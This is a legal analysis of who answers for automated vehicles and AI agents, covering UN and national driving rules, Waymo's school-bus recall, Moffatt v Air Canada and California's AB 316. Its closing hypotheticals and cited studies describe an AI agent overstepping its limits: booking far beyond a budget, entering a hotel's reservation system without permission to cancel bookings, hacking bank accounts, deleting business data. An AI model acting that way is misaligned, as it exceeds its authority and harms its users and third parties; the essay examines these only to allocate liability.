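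Fixed tests suit a country where carmakers certify their own vehicles, and they are much easier to enforce than safety cases. But a company can tune its software to pass a known test, and the result may no longer hold after the next update. Using fixed tests for common duties, such as stopping for school buses, and a safety case for the rest would probably work better than either method alone.

### How good is a competent and careful driver?

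Under the UN texts, an ADS must drive no worse than a "competent and careful" human would, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This driver is hypothetical, so each manufacturer has to work out what such a driver would do.

Engineers could model a careful human driver directly. If a simulated cyclist swerves in front of the car, they can calculate whether an alert person who braked after three quarters of a second would have stopped in time, and require the automated driving system (ADS) to match that performance. Or they could list what careful drivers do, such as slowing down beside a playground, and check that the system does the same. The draft guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs permits both methods without recommending one over the other. A British proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation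 document* (2026), would have manufacturers explain their method and take account of national differences.

The choice of data can lower the standard without anyone noticing. Crash statistics for all drivers include people who were drunk or looking at their phones, and a mediocre system may look careful by comparison, so the draft guidance calls for appropriate selection of such data. It is less clear what to do when careful driving and the rules conflict. Many competent people drive slightly over the limit to keep pace with traffic, but the regulations require an ADS both to match those drivers and to obey the limit.

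Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, the statement of safety principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. It must also aim to make Britain's roads safer overall, which the first aim alone would not guarantee. The Act has a separate test for traffic rules, under which a vehicle travels legally if the risk that it will commit a traffic infraction is acceptably low. This test allows for some violations, which seems realistic for a fleet that drives millions of miles, but the government will have to decide how many are acceptable.

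The European Union has had its own rules since 2022. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, published on EUR-Lex, also requires a safety management system and data from cars in use. It sets parameters for the traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities consider, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to choose only convenient ones.

### When these duties become binding

The regulators approved both UN texts on the same day, but the texts have different legal effects. No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members, including the EU and Japan, recognise one another's approvals. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave members six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. It won't bind members that have objected or given notice that they don't intend to apply it.

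The global version falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. Both countries voted for this version, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), but it binds no country until that country writes it into its own law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member should start the process of adopting all or part of the text after the vote, and explain in writing if it concludes that it cannot do so.

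| Text | Who has to show that the system is safe | Who reviews this | When it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Manufacturer | Approval authority | From about 30 January 2027, barring enough objections |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Manufacturer | Approval authority or designated assessor | Once a country adopts it |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Manufacturer | Approval authority | Already in force |
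| British Act | Company seeking authorisation | Transport secretary | Once the remaining provisions are in force |

The EU will probably bring No. 185 into its own approval system, according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog. However, the guidance on what evidence to submit is still a draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as its possible adoption date, so the first applicants may have to prepare their safety cases without a final version.

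### The cars that stopped for school buses and then drove on

The United States has no federal rule requiring a safety case, but it has long required manufacturers to correct safety defects. Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how this works when the defect is a failure to obey a traffic rule.

Drivers in Texas must stop, and remain stopped, for a school bus displaying its stop signals. Georgia has a similar rule. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta with no safety operator on board approached such a bus from a side street. It stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and away down the other side. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October.

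Waymo explained the cause in its recall report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had already designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. In August it released software that used a new method to predict what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and moved off to let the bus through. Not holding up buses is a reasonable design goal, but here the software put it ahead of the duty to stay stopped.

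Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case, which also dated from 22 September. In October engineers noticed that such cases were becoming more frequent and found the cause. On 30 October a company committee decided not to wait for the next regular software release. Between 5 and 17 November Waymo updated all 3,067 affected systems so that they no longer prioritized clearing the way over waiting for the bus. On 2 December, after the repair was finished, it decided to conduct a formal recall.

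Waymo knew of 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, so there was roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. Ordinary test driving could easily miss a fault that rare. A test aimed at school buses might have caught it, but only if the testers had repeated it after the August release and kept watching after the car stopped.

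Citations were also a poor measure of how often this happened. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by itself. At least some of its buses have cameras that film vehicles passing the extended stop arm, so its evidence didn't depend on Waymo.

### After the software update

According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district said five of its 19 cases came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo reassured it about the software updates. Some of those cars may not have had the new software yet, because the rollout took until 17 November. The district asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. NHTSA asked whether the company would do so, according to an email in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal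 school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo declined, saying it believed the update was sufficient.

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district's count had reached 24 by January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (National Transportation Safety Board, 2026) describes one of the new cases, which had a different cause. On 12 January an empty Waymo correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up students and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

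The human drivers were no better, but the incident shows that a claim about compliance can leave out a lot. The November update dealt with the car's mistaken attempts to clear the way, but this time a remote assistant gave the car the wrong answer. Waymo could train its assistants better, or design the car to stay put whenever it detects a flashing stop signal, whatever the assistant says. The UN texts don't help much yet, because the drafting group says it left remote assistance out of the first versions. The group expects to finish its next amendments by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

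On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents occurred after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and not every violation leads to a citation.

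Construction zones followed a similar pattern. In June 2026 Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall of up to 3,871 systems that might drive into closed-off parts of freeways, as NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) shows. California's freeway ban in November followed more such incidents. Waymo can update the software in every car it owns in less than two weeks, and no regulator could change the behavior of human drivers that fast. But the August release spread the school bus fault just as quickly, and finding out whether a repair has worked takes much longer than installing it.

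### The same duty under different traffic codes

Texas treats the owner of the ADS as the operator, while Georgia treats whoever set the car in motion as the operator. The recall covered both Austin and Atlanta, and neither definition affected it, because the federal duty falls on the manufacturer of the defective equipment. Waymo's report identifies that equipment as the ADS software. Jaguar built the car in the January incident, but Waymo was responsible for the system that drove it. Waymo would also have had this duty in Alabama, where the traffic code names the ADS itself as the operator. The UN regulations likewise put their duties on the manufacturer, regardless of whom a country's traffic code calls the driver.

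Waymo also owned every affected car, so it could install the update without asking anyone. If the cars had been privately owned, the manufacturer would still have had to write the new software, but it might have needed thousands of owners to accept it. Until they did, some would have been riding in cars that the manufacturer knew might drive past a stopped school bus.

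## Does naming the system as driver clarify or blur who must make it obey?

Federal law required Waymo to correct the school bus fault, whatever the local traffic code called its software. The code's choice of driver can still matter, because a recall deals with a fault across a whole fleet and can take months, while a police officer or a judge may need to know who had to stop for one particular bus. Supporters of designation think that naming the automated driving system (ADS) answers this question, but critics think nobody can use that answer.

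### What designation makes clear

Traffic rules bind drivers, so if a car has no driver, a lawyer can argue that nobody had to stop at the red light. A statute that makes the automated driving system (ADS) the driver defeats this argument for the whole traffic code. It also implies that the passenger is not the driver, so she needs no licence and commits no offence when the car speeds. Everyone then knows before the trip who counts as the driver.

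The point about passengers is largely right, but a legislature can protect them without making the software the legal driver. Britain gives the user immunity from driving offences, and Georgia waives the licence requirement. Naming the system as driver also protects a passenger only while the designation applies, and Alabama's ends as soon as the car prompts the passenger to take over.

Naming the system as driver also has the advantage of keeping the traffic code in force. Colorado and Britain achieve much the same result in other ways. Colorado separates rules about driving from rules about humans, while Britain imagines a human driver in the car's place. Both methods need more drafting than a short designation and are more likely to leave out a rule by accident.

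Widen and Koopman also argue that if software that replaces a driver were only equipment, which the federal government regulates, authority over driving could shift from the states to the federal government. Their "computer driver" category would keep it with the states. This matters in practice because states can order unsafe vehicles and drivers off the road, as Smith (2026) told a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*. Naming the system as driver may therefore clarify which government is in charge, even if the company in charge remains unclear. Widen and Koopman would go further and make the manufacturer pay for the computer's negligence.

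The weak point is the claim that it is now clear who the rules apply to. If the ADS is the driver, a rule that the driver must stop at a red light establishes what the car should do, but it doesn't require any company to ensure that the car stops.

### A duty addressed to software

The opposing argument has four steps:

1. A legal duty guides conduct only if its holder can understand it, comply with it and suffer a sanction for breaking it.
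2. Software cannot suffer a sanction.
3. A duty addressed to software therefore guides nobody's conduct.
4. Unless the statute passes the duty on, it lands on nobody, and if the statute passes it to the vehicle's owner, it may land on someone who cannot change the code.

The claim about what duties require is too strong. Judges often have a duty to give reasons, and if a judge fails to, a higher court may overturn the decision without punishing the judge. Software can also comply with many rules without understanding them, and may keep to a speed limit more reliably than most people. But it cannot respond to the law by itself. If a city lowers a limit from 30 to 20, the car keeps driving at 30 until it receives the new figure, so the duty works by guiding the person or company that has to arrange the update.

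The state can suspend software, which would protect the public whether or not the software can be deterred. As an incentive, though, suspension is a sanction on the company rather than the software, because the company loses the revenue and decides whether to correct the code.

Removing the need for a guilty mind doesn't solve the problem either. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) discusses the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy's suggestion that the law might hold a driving program criminally liable for speeding, which requires no intent. A court could then convict the program, but Kingston asks whom or what it would punish.

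Manufacturers still have federal safety duties and can still face product liability claims, so it is an exaggeration to say that nobody has the duty. But for the traffic code alone, the criticism fits a statute like Alabama's, which names only the ADS. Designation could even make it harder to hold a company responsible there, because a company charged with running a red light could argue that the legislature had considered who the operator was and had chosen something other than the company.

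South Dakota avoids this by imputing violations to the vehicle's owner. Defenders of the rule could compare the car owner to a dog owner, who cannot control everything the dog does but can keep it on a lead. The car owner can likewise leave the system off. The comparison works if the car owner knows about the danger. People usually know if their dog bites, but a car owner may not know what a recent software update changed. The car owner might have a claim against the manufacturer for the cost of the ticket, but few people would sue over a small fine.

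On balance, naming the system as driver clarifies what the car must do and whom the police should not pursue. But it leaves unclear who must make the car obey, unless the statute also names someone who can.

### The company behind the system

Smith told the senators that automated vehicles have drivers, and that "those drivers are the companies developing and deploying them". In his view, the companies drive through machine agents (the hardware and software) and human agents, such as the people who assist the cars remotely.

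This requires less legal change than it may seem to, because courts have long treated companies as acting through their employees. A company can read a new statute, change its software and pay a fine, so it meets every condition in the argument about duties.

Smith's description is also partly a legal fiction, because nobody at the company drives the car in the ordinary sense of the word. An engineer who wrote code in March did not drive a particular car past a bus in September. The description is still more useful than designating the ADS as the driver, because it puts the duty on someone who can act on it.

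A harder objection is that several companies may develop and deploy one vehicle. Smith (2019) wants a single driver because "when everyone is responsible, no one is responsible". In slides for a talk, Smith presented the Uniform Law Commission's registered provider as the answer. The provider is a company that remains the legal driver until a human intentionally ends automated operation. If Alabama had this rule, the provider would still be the driver while the woman in the Level 3 car put down her book.

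A statute that only describes the responsible company may not make clear which company that is. In February 2026 Congress was considering the SELF DRIVE Act, which relies on the term "manufacturer". Smith (2026), in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, warned that if courts read the term narrowly, vehicles could reach the road without ever having a manufacturer covered by the framework. A broad reading could cover many companies at once. Requiring one company to sign up in advance avoids both problems, because officials can look up its name.

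### The wrong answer from Michigan

In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo drove past a stopped school bus after a remote assistant in Michigan wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. Both the software and a human contributed to the violation.

The NTSB defines remote assistance as information or advice from a human somewhere else, so by that definition the assistant was not driving. If the ADS was the driver, it acted on bad advice, much as a human driver might believe a passenger who says the road is clear. The law would normally expect that driver to look for himself. Naming the ADS as driver therefore gives a sensible answer to whether the driver broke the rule, but it doesn't require anyone to find out why the assistant was wrong.

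Alabama's designation applies only while the ADS is "solely responsible for the driving task", and a lawyer could argue that the ADS is not solely responsible when the car asks a human about the bus before moving. Answering a question probably does not count as driving, but if a court disagreed, the section would not name any operator for the moment when the car passed the bus.

Texas could try to hold the assistant responsible, but this would repeat the problem of the moral crumple zone and would be a poor way to prevent the next violation. The assistant answered a prompt from the software, using whatever information the company's system supplied. Smith argues that remote workers need training, awareness of the situation and the technical means to help. He was writing about helping emergency crews, but the assistant needs the same things, and the company controls all of them.

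If the law treats the company as the driver, then Waymo drove past the bus, and nobody has to divide the fault between the software and the assistant before writing a ticket. If the assistant had worked for a contractor, Waymo could have pursued the contractor separately. Texas law has the same result because it makes the owner of the automated driving system the operator.

Treating the company as the driver also covers decisions that no single car or worker makes. During San Francisco's blackout in December 2025, requests from cars at dead traffic lights overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff. Smith points out that a federal advisory committee he vice-chaired had warned a year earlier about cars failing at such junctions. An assistant with a long queue of waiting cars could not have fixed the problem, but Waymo could have prepared by employing more people or designing cars that needed less help.

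### When the developer no longer exists

Suppose a developer goes bankrupt and leaves 5,000 privately owned cars on the road. This could become common, because vehicles stay in use for decades and, as Smith told the senators, can outlast the companies that made them. At first the cars drive as well as before. Then a city bans left turns at a junction, and the cars keep turning left there because nobody updates their maps.

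Under South Dakota's statute, the ADS is still the driver and still counts as licensed. The owners get the tickets, but they can't correct the map. They can switch the system off, which would solve the problem if every owner did, but each might wait for a ticket first. Under Alabama's statute, the lack of updates may breach the maintenance condition, which would leave the cars with no named operator.

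If the company that was the legal driver disappears, its cars no longer have a driver. The law can then treat them like any other car without a driver and forbid automated driving until another company takes over. This is hard on the owners, but the result is clear, and officials could enforce it through the Uniform Act's rule that a vehicle needs a provider to be registered. A federal recall would be much less effective because nobody would be left to carry it out. A law that names a company as the driver therefore also needs to include a power to stop the cars when the company disappears.

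Bankruptcy can also shift the cost of a crash onto the victim. When US law redistributes the share of a defendant who cannot pay, it usually divides that share among the other parties at fault, who can include the victim, in proportion to their fault (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*). In a California case the paper cites, an injured driver who was 20 per cent at fault absorbed twice as much of the unpaid share as a defendant who was 10 per cent at fault.

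Suppose a cyclist with a $30,000 injury was 20 per cent at fault, a garage that serviced the car 10 per cent, and the bankrupt developer 70 per cent. If the developer could pay, the cyclist would recover $24,000. Under the California rule, her share of the fault rises to about 67 per cent, and she recovers only $10,000, all from the garage. Compulsory insurance would protect her far better than any choice of legal driver.

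### Suing the ship

Maritime law has long allowed lawsuits against a ship itself, which lawyers call actions *in rem*. The victim of a collision can often bring one. A court officer arrests the ship, which means it may not leave port. The owner usually provides a bond or other security to get it released. If nobody does, the court can sell the ship and pay the victim from the proceeds.

The US Supreme Court applied this idea broadly in the nineteenth century. In *The Malek Adhel* (1844), the captain of an armed ship had attacked other vessels without the owners' knowledge. The Court upheld the ship's forfeiture even though the owners were innocent. In *The China* (1868), a steamship collided with another ship while under the command of a pilot whom New York law required it to take aboard. The Court held the steamship liable for the pilot's mistake.

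Treating the ship as the wrongdoer worked because a ship is valuable and a court can seize it. The victim got money even if the owner was abroad, and owners had a reason to hire better captains. The fiction did not require anyone to believe that a ship could learn from being punished. In 1997 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held in a case about cargo on the *Indian Grace* that a claim against the ship was really a claim against its owners. The cargo's owners therefore could not sue the ship after already winning against the shipowners in India.

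A similar action against a car might pay for a broken wrist, but not for a lifetime of care. But the designation statutes name the ADS, and much of an ADS is software. The copy in one car would be worth little at auction, and selling it would leave the same code driving every other car. A court could instead seize the rights to the software, but these may be the company's main asset, and a victim who can reach them could more simply sue the company. An action against a ship could compensate for harm because the ship was worth seizing, and naming software as the driver doesn't give a court a comparable asset.

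### When a computer's decision counts as the official's own

Some Australian statutes do the opposite and treat what a computer does as the act of a human official. The Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, for example, lets the head of the department arrange for programs under the department's control to make decisions, and treats each decision as the head's own. The Migration Act 1958 has a similar clause for the immigration minister, who can replace a decision with one more favourable to the applicant if the program malfunctioned.

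The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows what can happen without such a clause. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about $1.16 million, including $335,000 or so in interest. His accountants asked the office to cancel the interest. After talking to Pintarich, an official typed some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter saying that the office would accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and that this figure included the interest.

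Pintarich paid on time. The official had not read the letter before it went out and said he had never decided to cancel anything. In 2016 the tax office cancelled only part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the tax office had already used up its power to decide by sending the letter.

All three appeal judges thought the natural reading of the letter was the one Pintarich had relied on, but he lost by two votes to one. The majority held that there had been no decision because no official had gone through a mental process to reach one, as AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains. Pintarich had no way to check whether an official had done so. Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought a person could make a decision without explicitly thinking about it, or make one that differed from what they intended. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal that October,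 The Tax Institute (2018) reported.

Kerr's view seems better suited to automated government. The tax office chose the template and sent the letter, and Pintarich had no reason to suspect a mistake. *Deliberation and automation*, an article about the case, also argues for a more flexible interpretation of "decision". If the majority's reasoning applied to driving, a company could say that its software had passed the bus but nobody at the company had decided to. A deeming clause would defeat this excuse by making the result the company's own act, whether or not anyone thought about it.

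The Australian clause covers programs under the department's control, so the duty falls on someone who can have the program changed. South Dakota's imputation rule uses the same technique but places the duty on the vehicle's owner, who may not have that control.

### Do people who blame the machine spare its maker?

Naming the ADS as the driver might also affect how people assign blame. If a judge tells a jury that the ADS was the driver, jurors may blame the ADS and blame the company less. People seem willing to blame machines. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) found that respondents assigned punishment to AI systems and robots while largely viewing them as unaware of their actions.

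Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 180 people to divide responsibility for harm among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. The scenarios included photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. On average, participants assigned the AI about 8 per cent of the responsibility. They also rated how much of a mind the AI had on a seven-point scale. Each extra point was associated with 3.8 percentage points more blame for the AI and about 3 points less for the company. The association with company blame was small (Cohen's *f*² = 0.04), and blame for the programmer did not fall significantly.

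This result fits the worry about designation, but the evidence is weak. The shares of blame had to add up to 100 per cent, so people who blamed the AI more had to blame somebody else less. The result is also a correlation, and people who see minds in machines may differ in other ways.

Blaming a machine doesn't necessarily reduce the blame people place on humans. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants in total. People who thought machines could deserve blame blamed them about as much as they blamed the humans involved. Developers and users still received a lot of blame.

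Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked participants to rate each party separately from 0 to 100. In one story, a user told an AI to make money, and it chose to hack bank accounts. The 56 people who read this version gave the AI an average blame score of 73.7 and the user 49.7, a moderate difference (*d* = 0.48). Another 78 people read a version in which the developer had skipped security tests and the user had left the AI unsupervised. Blame for the user fell to 36.4, seemingly because of the developer's negligence, while judgments of the AI hardly changed. The AI's role did not excuse the developer, whom participants considered about as much a cause of the harm as the AI.

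Nguyen and colleagues came closest to imitating a trial. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each of them two of four cases in which a chatbot or AI agent had contributed to harm. The jurors divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked the jurors to divide the fault again among the other three.

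Among participants who passed an attention check for both cases, 36 per cent gave the AI some fault at least once. One participant assigned 65 per cent of the fault to an AI that deleted business data and saw no reason to blame the company separately. When the AI was no longer an option, part of its share went to the victim or user, instead of all going to the company, in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed it (73 per cent).

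That figure overstates the problem if jurors were only scaling up everyone's share. One participant first gave the victim 10 per cent of the blame, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. If the company had absorbed the AI's share, it would have ended up with 55 per cent. If the other three shares had grown in proportion, the company would have had about 47 per cent and the victim about 12. The participant instead raised the victim's share to 25 per cent and cut the company's to 30. Compared with proportional scaling, blame moved to the victim or user in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27 per cent.

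The experiment had no comparison group that repeated the task with the AI still included, so some participants may simply have changed their minds. None of the cases involved a car, and none of these studies tested a statute that names the AI as the legal driver, so they don't show that designation would let manufacturers escape responsibility. They do suggest, as a precaution, that jurors asked to assign the ADS a share of fault should also be told who takes over that share.

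Under employment law, when an employee causes harm at work, courts can add the employee's share of responsibility to the employer's. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case in which the court added the employee's 19 per cent to the employer's 45 per cent, making the employer responsible for 64 per cent. A statute could treat the ADS and its company the same way.

### Four questions to ask of any provision

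To tell whether a provision makes anyone responsible for the vehicle obeying the law, a reader can ask who can change the vehicle's behaviour, who learns of violations, who pays, and whom the state can stop. It helps to answer these questions for a particular car, because a provision that works well for a robotaxi can work badly for a privately owned car.

| Provision | Who can change the behaviour | Who learns of violations | Who pays | Whom the state can stop |
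|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama's designation | Developer | Whoever the police decide to tell | Not stated | Not stated |
| South Dakota, private car | Developer | Vehicle's owner | Vehicle's owner | Not stated |
| Texas, robotaxi company that owns its ADS | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| Britain, once the Act is fully in force | Self-driving entity, directly or through its supplier | Self-driving entity | Self-driving entity | Self-driving entity |
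| Action against a ship | Owner and crew | Owner, on arrest at the latest | Owner, through the ship | The ship |

Ideally, the same company appears in every column. If the names differ, the next thing to check is whether the person who pays can make the developer correct the fault. A finance company that leases out 500 cars might write that requirement into its contract, but someone who buys one car almost certainly can't.

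The power to stop a company may come from a different law than the one that names the driver. In Texas, that power comes from the authorisation scheme for commercial driverless vehicles. The new rules require licensing, emergency response plans and closer oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

It also matters who holds that power. When Waymo's cars kept passing school buses, Austin's school district could ask the company to keep them off the road at certain hours but could not force it to. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to stop, and notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars instead. Texas law's designation of Waymo as the operator gave the school district no power to order either measure.

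## Who answers today for what a general-purpose AI agent does?

A general-purpose AI agent is an AI system that pursues varied goals by taking actions in software or the world, without being confined to one licensed task. The same agent might book a hotel and reorganise a company's database. A robotaxi only drives passengers, and in many places officials can look up the company permitted to operate it. No traffic code designates an operator for a general-purpose agent, and its user normally needs no permit.

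Current law mostly treats a general-purpose AI agent as an instrument, like a telephone or a forklift, and treats its actions as those of the person or company using it. This works fairly well for contracts, because lawmakers dealt with automated ordering more than 25 years ago, but less well when an agent harms someone who never agreed to deal with it.

### Contracts that no human has read

A contract needs two parties who agree. If a shop's computer accepts an order with no employee involved, the shop might argue that nobody there agreed to anything, much as the Australian judges in Pintarich's case held that nobody at the tax office had made a decision. In the United States, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, drafted by what is now the Uniform Law Commission, rules this argument out. Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to the law firm Proskauer's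 *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without human review. Two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions" (West Virginia Legislature, *Automated transaction*).

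Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record or signature "is attributable to a person if it was the act of the person", which can be proved in any manner, for instance by showing that a security procedure worked. The section doesn't specify when a program's act is a person's act. In its official comments, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws explains that an electronic agent is a tool, and that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. If a company programs its computer to order paper when stocks run low, the order is the company's act. The federal E-SIGN statute also accepts contracts made by electronic agents, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

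The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset rules. They foresaw that artificial intelligence might let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", but left courts to adapt the definition if that happened. A buyer whose agent placed a bizarre order therefore has some room to argue that the order was not her act.

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, directly addresses unexpected actions by automated systems. It defines an automated system as one that can act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person", and includes "non-deterministic" systems, which may respond differently to the same input. Most current AI agents would meet this definition.

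Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing what a system does. If they haven't, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The user cannot avoid this just because the result was unexpected. Under Article 8, however, the other party cannot rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

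Suppose a supplier's AI agent offers 100 laptops at $1 each. A customer who accepts must know the price is a mistake, so he cannot insist on delivery. If the agent offers them at 10 per cent below the usual price, the customer has no reason to suspect a mistake, and the supplier has to honour the offer even if nobody there approved the discount. This seems a fair division of risk, since the supplier chose to let software set prices.

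The model law has no force until a country enacts it. It is meant to supplement older UNCITRAL texts on electronic commerce, which more than 100 jurisdictions have enacted, according to the UN Information Service (2024). Businesses can already write their own attribution procedure into a contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that build on the model law, but the European Law Institute had not approved them as of May.

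### Why a program is not an agent in the legal sense

The phrase "electronic agent" is misleading, because in US agency law an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under the principal's control. Courts often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. It concludes that a computer program cannot be an agent or a principal. A program is not a legal person, so it cannot consent to the relationship or owe anyone loyalty. The Restatement calls programs "instrumentalities" of the people who use them, even when they malfunction in ways nobody anticipated.

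Suppose an employer tells her human assistant to spend at most $1,500 on a hotel, and he signs a contract for $4,000. The contract binds her if her own conduct gave the hotel reason to believe that he had authority to sign it. If it didn't, the hotel can usually claim against the assistant. If software makes the same booking and a court releases the user, the hotel cannot claim against the software. This gives courts a reason to hold the user to the contract.

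When an AI agent injures a stranger, the instrument theory tends to favour the company. An employer generally has to pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes while doing his job, even if the employer chose and supervised him well. That rule applies only if the employee committed a wrong, which an instrument cannot do. Someone harmed by a program must usually show that the company itself was careless or that the product was defective. Companies that replace employees with software may therefore become harder to sue, which is one reason some scholars want to give AI agents legal duties.

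### The airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, travelled and applied, but the airline refused.

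In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

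Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which required showing that the airline owed its customers reasonable care, that its information was misleading because it had not taken that care, and that relying on the information had cost Moffatt money. The link to the correct policy did not excuse the airline, because the airline could not explain why customers should trust one part of its site more than another.

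Air Canada's argument would have been weak even if a human employee had given the wrong answer, because companies are normally liable for what their staff tell customers. The decision does not bind other courts, and the case was easy because the airline ran the website and the chatbot only gave information. A court would have more to decide if one company had built the chatbot, another had deployed it, and the chatbot had taken an action that neither had asked for.

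### California rules out one excuse

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a broader version of the airline's argument. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law is not limited to general-purpose agents, so a robotaxi company could not use the argument either.

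The bill does not make anyone automatically liable. An injured person still has to prove every part of her claim, and the defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of others. Suppose an agent deletes a client's files. The company that supplied it cannot argue in its defense that the agent acted on its own. But the company can argue that no reasonable company would have expected the deletion, because it had run the agent 10,000 times without losing a file. The two arguments are similar, and a good lawyer will try to present the agent's autonomy as evidence that the harm was unforeseeable.

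Few courts would have accepted the defence that the machine acted independently, which the bill forbids, so the bill may change few results. Its main benefit is probably that lawyers for the developer, the business and the user have to argue about what each of them did. Alabama's traffic statute has no comparable safeguard for victims.

### A hotel booking that goes wrong

Suppose a developer in California licenses an AI agent to a travel firm, which offers it to customers under the firm's name. A woman asks the agent to book a room in Los Angeles for no more than $900. It books a non-refundable suite for $2,400.

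The customer used the AI agent to find a room, and the travel firm used it to sell bookings. UNCITRAL's phrase "for that purpose" could describe either use, so it is unclear whose instrument the AI agent was. The firm, unlike the software, can be an agent in the legal sense. The customer authorised the firm to spend $900, and the firm exceeded that authority through its AI agent. If giving the firm her card details led the hotel to believe that she had approved the price, she may be bound by the booking, but she could then claim the extra $1,500 from the firm. If she isn't bound, the hotel can claim against the firm, so the firm should bear the loss in either case.

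Whether the developer must reimburse the firm depends on their contract. If the same fault affects 1,000 customers, the firm loses $1.5 million. If the contract limits the developer's liability to a year's licence fees, say $200,000, the firm would bear the other $1.3 million. The developer would pay about 13 per cent of the cost, even though it is probably the only one able to correct the fault.

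Now suppose the hotel is full, and the agent gets into its reservation system without permission and cancels 30 other bookings to free a room. The hotel spends $12,000 finding those guests somewhere else to stay. It has no contract that covers this, so it sues the developer, the firm and the customer for negligence.

| Defendant | What the hotel would try to show | The likely reply |
|---|---|---|
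| Customer | She gave the agent careless instructions | She only asked for a room |
| Travel firm | It gave the agent too much freedom or did not monitor it | It followed the developer's instructions |
| Developer | It should have known that the agent might do this | Its tests showed no such behaviour, or the firm switched off a safeguard |

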